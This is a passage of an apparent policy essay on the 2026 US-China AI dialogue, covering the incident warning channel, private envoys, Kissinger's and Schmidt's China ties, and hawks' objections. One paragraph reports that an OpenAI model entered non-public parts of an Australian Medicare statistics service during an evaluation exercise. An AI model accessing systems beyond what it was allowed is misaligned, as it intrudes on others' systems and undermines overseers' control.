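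The talks did not cover chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation had used the AI talks to fight such restrictions. In 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue and a warning channel without getting any relief from the chip controls, which is probably the biggest change since Geneva.

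### What the dialogue contains

Bessent gave the fullest description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. China's public summary did not list these last two American expectations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

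The channel could be used to explain incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its staff could easily have taken the intrusion from an American company for espionage or the start of an attack. A prompt message from Washington might have stopped them from retaliating.

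The governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche thinks the lack of shared criteria could lead one side to mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what information a notification would contain.

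These details are hard to settle. If the governments set the reporting threshold low, each would have to tell its rival about embarrassing failures and indirectly reveal what its newest models can do. If they set it high, the warning may come after the other side has reacted. A government can report only what it knows, and private companies run the models, so the channel depends on how quickly a company tells its own government.

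The recipient must also believe the message, because a state that had carried out a deliberate attack could call it an accident. The players in the 2024 Thailand exercise thought that only evidence of testing could resolve this doubt, so exchanging testing practices could make the warning channel more credible, if the two governments agree to do so.

### What Chinese experts wanted

Some prominent Chinese figures had asked for talks before Mythos appeared. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published after the May summit. Mythos did not create the idea, but it probably made the American government want talks more.

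The newsletter also collects Chinese scholars' writing from around the time of the summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who helps run the dialogue with Brookings, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She wanted exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents, partly because one side could misread a malfunction as an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to work out detailed "red lines". He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

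Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was the clearest about conditions. She wrote that China would not accept a passive role in rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also did not want safety used as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and she wanted developing countries to have a say.

The most surprising contribution was an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks. It cited Mythos and warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Two years earlier in Geneva, Chinese officials had dismissed such fears as academic. The essay is not government policy, but it suggests that the subject had become respectable in Beijing.

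### What unofficial visitors contributed

The best-documented private trip began on 22 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, went to Shanghai and Beijing for six days with Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Kelly had served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon center. They spoke at two conferences about loss of control and talked privately with researchers, company representatives and some officials.

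Beall drew on Western and Confucian ideas to argue for restraint, and Elmgren explained technical ways of overseeing systems too complex for people to supervise alone. Kelly presented a method for spotting early signs that people were losing control of an AI system, based on how intelligence agencies look for signs of a coming crisis. His contribution is the closest of the three to the channel the governments later agreed on, though his method would help a government notice trouble rather than tell the other government about it.

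In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described their trip as "quiet preparatory work" of the kind that serious dialogue requires. They did not say that it had influenced the summit, which had not yet taken place. They wrote that while they were in China, a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent described the administration's existing work on AI risks and confirmed that AI would be on the summit agenda. The Journal later reported that both governments were still considering whether to include it in early May. On either account, American officials were working on the subject before the three men came home, so the trip did not give them the idea. The trip may have helped the Chinese officials whom the three men met to prepare, but nobody on the Chinese side has said so.

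There is even less evidence that Kissinger's former colleagues influenced the dialogue. According to Digital Watch, Mundie's exchanges with Tsinghua and Chinese companies continued "in parallel" with the official preparations, but this does not establish that either influenced the other. Schmidt's speeches in Shanghai and Washington show his views, but nothing in the public record connects him or Allison to Bessent's proposals.

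The people who run Track II dialogues are more likely sources. Singer, who convenes such meetings for the Carnegie Endowment, wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that the governments should begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. Six months later Bessent announced that he expected an exchange on testing. Xiao published her call for incident communication the day before Singer's article and four months before Bessent proposed his alert system. But both wrote too late to have inspired the hotline, because the Journal had already reported that one was under discussion. They could have influenced officials earlier through private briefings, but neither has claimed this.

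Outsiders probably had their best opportunity to give advice in the summer, when Chinese officials were deciding whom to send and what to discuss. A Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing that August had AI on its agenda. A published account of what the serving officials there reported to their ministries would be more useful than another comparison of texts.

Bessent's choice of audience in November is a small sign that officials and private groups are close. A year earlier, the National Committee's Track II delegates had asked for lasting points of contact between the governments. But Bessent was telling his audience about something he had already agreed to.

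Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had the most visible access of any private citizen in 2026, attending the summits in Beijing and Washington. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, but the presidents' talks gave it no new opening to do so. Anthropic probably affected the diplomacy more than any private visitor because it built Mythos and decided who could use it, although its aim was not to bring the two governments together.

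### How the terms compare with Kissinger's proposals

The arrangements of 2026 resemble the plan Kissinger gave The Economist in 2023 more closely than Biden's did. Under that plan, a few trusted advisers would stay in touch and the presidents would review their work regularly. Bessent and He have their presidents' confidence and deal with each other regularly, and AI has come up at all three of the leaders' meetings this year. But the leaders met so often because of trade and because China was hosting APEC and the United States the G20, and Bessent and He were negotiating over tariffs before they took up AI.

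Kissinger had left open what each side should disclose about its models. Singer suggested that the two sides could discuss how to organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But they should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that would make a model more dangerous. Bessent's planned exchange on testing would need some such limit. The exchange resembles Kissinger's "baby steps", although Kissinger wanted the two sides to tell each other what their models could do, while Bessent's plan is about how to test them.

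The governments have not adopted the more distinctive proposals in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They have announced no joint advisory group of scientists, and in Shenzhen Trump rejected global rules, which leaves little room for an international agency. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should not become arms control. They think each side should share what it has learned and then act for its own reasons, without trading concessions. The talks so far look close to that, which is roughly what Dumbacher's history of cyberwarfare would lead one to expect.

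Most of what the governments did agree to has an obvious source elsewhere. The warning channel is modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the understanding on military decisions extends the Lima statement. American policy in 2026 as a whole is closer to what Schmidt's commission recommended in 2021, which was talking to China while trying to stay ahead of it and keeping chips out of the negotiations. But an administration that wanted to reduce one danger without giving up its lead could have arrived at the same policy without reading the commission's report.

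## How China hawks judged this route

China hawks have written a great deal about Kissinger, Schmidt and the Biden administration's contacts with Beijing, but very little of it concerns AI. Most of them were discussing trade, climate or military talks, so their arguments may not apply to private diplomacy on AI. Their warnings about what American officials might concede are more convincing than their suspicions of the envoys.

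### Going around the elected government

Gordon Chang, a senior fellow at the Gatestone Institute and a persistent critic of Beijing, reacted on the day Xi received Kissinger in July 2023. He posted that Xi's words suggested that Xi thought Kissinger had advanced China's interests over America's, the conservative website Townhall (2023) reported. That week he also told Fox News (2023) that Beijing's approach to Kissinger was "a sign of desperation" and that Kissinger's influence on American policy was "a shadow of itself". The two remarks fit together awkwardly, because if Kissinger had so little influence left, Beijing could not get far around the administration by talking to him.

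The best-known complaint came from the White House. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, called it "unfortunate that a private citizen can meet with the defence minister" when the US government could not, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *White House regrets Kissinger had better access in Beijing* (2023). He said the administration wanted to solve this by reopening military lines of communication, because the risk of miscalculation rises when tensions are high and those lines are closed. Kirby was complaining that Beijing would not talk to US officials, and he wanted more talks, but Townhall printed his remarks below Chang's post, which made the two men sound as if they agreed.

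Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, thought there had already been far too many meetings with Chinese officials. On the day Xi met Kissinger, he said that administration officials had chased Chinese diplomats around the world "like ardent suitors", according to the committee.

Kissinger's team informed the administration of the trip in early June, a senior State Department official told Hansler and Atwood, so officials had more than a month to object. But hawks could fairly complain that China's defense minister met Kissinger after refusing to meet Lloyd Austin.

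The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who is not a China hawk, offered a different explanation in a Politico Magazine article shared by Foreign Policy (2023). He wrote that Chinese leaders have long liked to deal with one senior person in each administration, such as Henry Paulson under George W. Bush or Tom Donilon under Obama, but had found nobody similar under Trump or Biden. He saw their praise of Kissinger as a painless way to ask for such a person. If Drezner is right, Beijing wanted a better route into the government more than a way around it. He predicted that the visit would "not matter a whit" to US-China relations. Sim, in *How China’s ‘old friend’ diplomacy may be hurting more than helping*, also reported that observers doubted how well such intermediaries work.

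In *How Kissinger became an asset of China*, Isaac Stone Fish calls Kissinger "an agent of Chinese influence" from 1982, when Kissinger started his consulting firm. He means that Kissinger weakened American policies that Beijing disliked, not that he was a paid spy. For example, he says Kissinger argued for a lighter response to the Tiananmen massacre and reportedly persuaded Trump not to meet the Dalai Lama. In his account, the Communist Party had first cultivated Kissinger as a friend through its United Front work, its long practice of winning over useful outsiders. Kissinger's representative called the allegation libellous and said that his relationship with China was "in the highest and best tradition of American statesmanship".

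The accusation is hard to test because Stone Fish believes that the best agents do not know they are agents. A man who sincerely wanted good relations with China would behave just like one whom Beijing had recruited without his knowledge, so a denial could prove little. Stone Fish asks why readers should not assume that Kissinger's views came from his intellect and long experience, and answers with former colleagues' complaints that he was manipulative. Those complaints are poor evidence that Beijing fooled Kissinger, as the theory requires.

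Kissinger's work on AI is a somewhat better test of whether he was an agent of influence, since such an agent ought to ask for what Beijing wants. He told a Shanghai conference that separating the two economies would make AI harder to manage, which suited China. But his plan with Allison did not propose easing American chip controls, and Chinese officials in Geneva dismissed the danger he stressed most.

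### Kissinger's clients

Kissinger Associates kept its client list secret. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, in a 2001 book quoted in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium*, named American Express, Coca-Cola and H.J. Heinz among its past or present clients and said the firm's contracts forbade any mention of the arrangement. In 1989 Senator Jesse Helms demanded to see the list before he would consider confirming one of the firm's employees as deputy secretary of state, but according to The Nation's *Henry Kissinger, War Criminal*, he didn't get it.

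George W. Bush later appointed Kissinger to chair the commission on the September 11 attacks, but Kissinger soon resigned. The Nation reports that he left rather than hand over the list. Quartz's *At 93, Henry Kissinger is still doing deals and courting controversy* reports that he cited the difficulty of resolving concerns about conflicts of interest, which is consistent with The Nation's account.

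The secrecy is well documented, but the claim that clients shaped his advice is an inference, one that dates back to at least 1989. That summer, Kissinger defended Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, and condemned Congress for imposing sanctions. A reader replied in a letter, which the Los Angeles Times printed as *Kissinger's View of China Crisis*, that Kissinger might be representing clients who wanted to keep their access to Chinese markets. The reader wanted the paper to label his articles accordingly. Drezner made a similar argument about the 2023 visit, writing that Kissinger sold companies his access to leaders and that a hawkish American policy threatened that access. Neither writer identified a client whose business depended on what Kissinger said.

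Hitchens described the match between Kissinger's advice and his business as "a harmony of interests, rather than a conflict". He meant it as an insult. The match makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Kissinger's opinions or his business interests came first, though his interest in good relations with Beijing predated the firm by about eleven years.

There is no public evidence that any of Kissinger's clients had a particular stake in talks on AI. Such talks might have calmed relations a little, which would have helped anyone who did business in China, but that is a weak motive for a campaign that took up so much of his last years. Still, Kissinger chose to keep his clients secret. Praise for his statesmanship does not address the complaint that when he recommended talks with China in 2023, readers could not check who was paying him for advice on the country.

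### Schmidt's Chinese investments

Much more is known about Schmidt's money. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S*, an April 2024 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, relies on tax filings, flight records and government emails. In 2019, while Schmidt was chairing the AI commission, a nonprofit that he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund called Gaoling Feeder. The fund passes investors' money to a larger one run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse has invested in Alibaba and Baidu, and it led a $55 million funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use. The nonprofit's latest filing still showed a stake of more than $16 million. Bloomberg had earlier reported that another Schmidt foundation held shares in Alibaba and Tencent.

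In its final report, the commission called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and cited it as an example of what the West was competing against. SCSP, the commission's private successor, is a program of the nonprofit that holds the stake. The Tech Transparency Project concludes that Chinese AI companies may be indirectly funding a think tank that warns Americans about them. This is possible, since any profit would go to the nonprofit, but the claim makes a small investment sound like sponsorship.

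Northrop put Schmidt's fortune at about $20 billion in 2022, so the stake was less than 0.1% of that. A charity also owns the stake, so Schmidt could not simply keep the profits. It is hard to believe that a holding this small would change his view of China, and he became more hawkish after 2019.

SCSP declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt's venture fund, Schmidt Futures, did not respond. Schmidt came closest to answering in a disclosure form for his May 2023 testimony to Gallagher's committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). He wrote that he had numerous investments and held some of them "as a passive limited partner" in funds that others managed, a role in which an investor does not choose what the fund buys. A year earlier, his spokesperson told Northrop that his charitable work complied with every legal and ethical requirement.

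The emails are more awkward for Schmidt than the investment. In September 2019 someone at Schmidt Futures asked the commission's staff to suggest people for him to meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The commission's research director was happy to help, and the Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks that included a page on interesting companies in Beijing. Ethics rules bar people in Schmidt's position from using government staff for personal purposes. The Tech Transparency Project said the request could have broken those rules, but it did not show what advice the staff gave. Learning about Chinese AI companies was also part of the commission's work, so the trip may have had both personal and official purposes.

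Schmidt was in China from 19 to 24 November 2019. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who had become an investor in Chinese AI, and appeared on a panel with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. He also met Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and joined her at a separate event with Kissinger. According to a Tsinghua University summary, he told Fu that the United States "should not treat China as an enemy, but as a competitor" and should let China develop AI. Two weeks earlier, the US government commission he chaired had warned Congress that strategic competitors would use AI to threaten Americans. His message in Beijing was less of a reversal than it may seem, because a country can be a competitor and a threat without being an enemy, and Schmidt drew the same distinction in San Francisco in 2026. But because he chaired the commission, Fu may not have believed that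 he was speaking only for himself.

Schmidt's American interests were far larger. He made several direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. Newsio reported that Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest", though technically a legal one. Newsio found no indication that Schmidt had broken any rules. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued the commission for its records, told Northrop that one person with a vested interest should not control so much of federal AI policy.

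These holdings would benefit from alarm about China and the government spending that follows. Schmidt also opposed regulating American AI companies in a December 2021 interview, suggesting that the country "wait until something bad happens". That same month he told the Council on Foreign Relations that talks with other powers should come before a disaster. Critics who attribute his opinions to his money therefore have a stronger case that he profits from rivalry than that he is soft on China, but the hawks have mostly argued that he is soft.

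### What China might win by talking

Gallagher's main objection was that engagement led the United States to make concessions before talks had begun. In The Wall Street Journal that June, Gallagher (2023) said that Biden was reviving an approach that had failed for 30 years, which he called "zombie engagement". *Gallagher’s Zombie Militarism*, a hostile reply by Daniel Larison, quotes him as writing, "We give up the farm simply to get to the negotiating table." Once there, Gallagher argued, American officials make further concessions because they need "deliverables" to announce. In July he said that, for the sake of talks, the administration had delayed ending licenses for exports to Huawei, limiting American investment in critical Chinese industries, and imposing penalties for the treatment of the Uyghurs.

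Larison answered that Gallagher's alternative was "mindless aggressive posturing", but this does not address the delays. A better answer is that diplomacy did not stop new restrictions, though Gallagher may well have been right that it slowed them. Biden restricted investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing in August 2023. He tightened the chip controls that October, a month before meeting Xi at Woodside. In May 2024, a week before the AI talks in Geneva, the Commerce Department revoked some of the licenses that let American companies supply Huawei.

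*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published by the Los Angeles Times on the eve of the 2026 Beijing summit, described a more specific danger. In earlier negotiations, China had won easier terms by claiming to be behind the United States. The article cited China's entry to the World Trade Organization and its agreement with Obama on hacking, and reported that Washington now believes both put American companies at a disadvantage.

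China joined the WTO in 2001 as a developing country, with looser limits on farm subsidies than rich members have. American critics say it kept subsidizing state companies and pressing foreign firms to hand over technology while its exporters had secure access to the American market. In 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on those terms.

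The cyber agreement is a closer parallel to the AI talks. In September 2015 Obama and Xi said that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms' benefit, and they agreed to set up a hotline. In return, China avoided immediate sanctions that the Obama administration had been preparing against Chinese companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun the year before. China kept its promise for perhaps two or three years, and by 2018 American officials were saying publicly that it had broken the agreement.

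After his experience in Geneva, Daniel Remler advised the Trump administration to go into AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests" rather than avoid it. His doubts about China's professed lack of interest in AGI matter because, if Chinese negotiators can persuade Americans that only the United States is racing toward dangerous systems, they can argue that only the United States needs to slow down. Remler did not believe China had fallen behind on purpose. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some thought they might never catch up.

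Some people at Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy with China, were worried too. The Los Angeles Times reported concerns there that Beijing could exploit its position as the weaker party to "entangle American industry" just as the industry neared its greatest achievement. The newspaper did not name these people or say how many there were. They also had a commercial reason to worry, since any limit on frontier models would restrain their company. Even so, their concern deserves more weight than the same warning from someone who opposes all talks. Two industry sources said insiders were advising the administration to seek narrow deals on particular risks, like the understanding on nuclear weapons, and to avoid a sweeping agreement.

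This distinction settles much of the argument. A cap on model capability would bind only the United States until China reached it, giving China time to catch up. Hawks are right to call that a concession. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, or to report a serious AI accident, places similar demands on both countries, whichever has the better models. So far the two governments have agreed only to measures of this second kind.

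The concern is strongest over export controls. The AI talks have not loosened any. But in November 2025, as part of a trade truce, the Trump administration suspended for a year a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, while China suspended new curbs on rare earth minerals. Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated that truce, and they now also handle AI. American negotiators have therefore already traded away one technology restriction, at least temporarily. This is a sounder reason for suspicion than either of the older precedents, but it applies to the official negotiators, since private envoys cannot lift an export control.

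### Promises that nobody can check

Hawks often say that China will break any agreement that nobody can verify, and software is especially hard to inspect. Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a broader version of this argument in Foreign Affairs in April 2024. They compared Biden's policy to the détente of the 1970s, the easing of tensions with the Soviet Union that Kissinger helped design. They argued that the policy would win little cooperation from Beijing and convince Chinese leaders that they could cause trouble without being punished, according to the South China Morning Post's *US policy on China must pivot to cold-war stance from managing competition*. They accused Biden of putting a short-term thaw ahead of a long-term victory.

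Both the essay and the former officials' replies, which Foreign Affairs later published, addressed Biden's China policy as a whole. According to ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, the critics included Rush Doshi, who had just spent three years on Biden's National Security Council. The Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris* defends Kissinger against this reading of the 1970s. It argues that his détente combined engagement with containment, which suited a country with a weak economy and a public tired of war. Republicans who want uncompromising containment may be overestimating how well the United States would do in a confrontation, while Biden may have paid too little attention to deterrence. This defense is plausible as history, and it makes Kissinger less of an opponent for Pottinger than the essay suggests, since both men would have kept up military pressure on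 Beijing.

Neither of these arguments shows whether China would keep a promise about AI. The cyber agreement is the best evidence that it might not, but that agreement required China to give up something profitable. Beijing has no comparable motive for letting software decide when to launch a nuclear missile. Chinese officials would be more likely to cheat by taking part in exchanges on testing and revealing very little, which would lose the United States some time.

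Senator Richard Blumenthal's fear that talks would help China steal technology also has some support. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. The memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. Stopping the talks would not stop the copying, because Chinese companies were already doing it by questioning the models from outside. Careful negotiators can also withhold the most useful details. Exchanges on testing could still be useful. The Carnegie Endowment described tests in both countries as immature and mostly unstandardized, and noted that a model may change after its release as the developer updates it. Better tests would therefore help the United States even if China lied about its own.

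A September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review replies in general terms that each side needs to see enough of what the other fears, and of how it is dealing with those fears, to keep suspicion from escalating. The column says success does not require trusting Beijing or negotiating a package deal.

In *Less Than Nothing to Show for Failed Biden-Xi Summit*, written twelve days after the Woodside summit, Bryan Burack (2023) rejects the premise behind this diplomacy. He says the summit had failed before it began, because tensions with China do not come from inadequate communication. He has a point about Taiwan, where each government understands the other's position very well and objects to it. But officials in a country affected by an AI accident could mistake it for an attack unless someone explained it quickly.

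The hawks' hardest doubt to answer about China's reliability is whether Beijing would take a call on the AI incident channel. An explanation of an incident is useful only if the other side is willing to hear it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused the call. The two militaries already had ways to reach each other, but China chose not to use them when they were needed. Neither government has published anything that shows why the AI incident channel would work better.

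### How the hawks divide

Some hawks object to almost any official contact. When John Kerry went to Beijing in July 2023 to discuss climate change, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, called the trip "another weak attempt to appease a dictatorship" (Blackburn, 2023, *Blackburn Statement On John Kerry's Visit To Communist China*). She wanted the government to concentrate on hampering China instead. A month earlier Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, had told Fox News that another official American visit was itself "a concession demanded by the Chinese". Someone who believes this has to reject talks on AI too, whatever the agenda.

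Other hawks will accept a meeting if the United States concedes nothing. Before Biden met Xi at Woodside, Republicans on the House China committee wanted Xi to change China's behavior, for example by ending military operations on Taiwan's side of the Taiwan Strait's median line, according to The New York Sun's *Biden Would Be Wise To Concede Nothing at High-Stakes Meeting With Xi*. Some also object to Kissinger on moral grounds. National Review's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Legacy on China* (2023) praises his intelligence but condemns his "realism devoid of fundamental values". This objection has no bearing on whether the AI talks he proposed would reduce the danger.

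The table separates critics who discussed AI talks from those who discussed engagement generally. It includes Remler and two senators who are not hawks in every respect, because they addressed the AI talks directly.

| Person | What he or she was judging | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Chang | Kissinger's visit in July 2023 | Beijing was courting a man whose influence had faded |
| Stone Fish | Kissinger's consulting and his friendship with Beijing | Kissinger served Chinese influence, perhaps unknowingly |
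| Gallagher | Official engagement in 2023 | Washington makes concessions just to get meetings |
| Gallagher and Pottinger | Biden's China policy in 2024 | The United States should aim for victory |
| Burack | The Woodside summit, which produced the first AI talks | Better communication would not reduce tensions |
| Blackburn | Kerry's climate trip | Talks of this kind are appeasement |
| Richard Blumenthal | Official AI talks in 2026 | China is untrustworthy and would probably steal technology |
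| James Lankford | Official AI talks in 2026 | Some dialogue on limits is necessary |
| Daniel Remler | Official AI talks in 2026 | Talk, but with realistic expectations |

The people who judged the AI talks were generally more accepting than those who judged engagement as a whole. The sample is too small to prove much, and hawks who thought the subject unimportant may not have commented. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to a dialogue but would need to know the details. The senators did not divide along party lines, since Lankford was in favor and Blumenthal was doubtful.

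Hawks who have publicly accepted official AI talks but objected specifically to private envoys are hard to find. Chang and Stone Fish were writing about Kissinger's China work generally, and the senators were asked only about talks between governments. The position would make sense, since officials answer to the president and Congress, while Kissinger did not have to name his clients.

Policymakers' opinions also mattered less in 2026 than one might expect. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance, because most saw a winner-take-all race. Trump agreed to talks within a week of the article.

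Some people who worry about AI safety also want the United States to stay ahead, because a year's lead, unlike one of a few weeks, would let American developers spend several months testing a dangerous model without China overtaking them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in a long 2024 essay, and expected that a clear American lead would also let Washington offer China a deal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that year that democracies should first gain a decisive advantage and then use it to bargain with their rivals. In January 2025 he and Pottinger co-wrote an article calling for stronger chip controls, though Pottinger's goal was victory over the Communist Party, while Amodei was also concerned that somebody might lose control of the technology.

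This approach accepts negotiation, but only once the American lead is secure. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, from May 2026, gives reasons to doubt that the lead ever will be. Chinese systems now tend to match the best American ones some months later, and the shortage of chips pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of the ones they had. That October, Schmidt estimated the lead at six months. One long round of safety testing would use up most of a lead that short, and American developers would then need China to be careful too.
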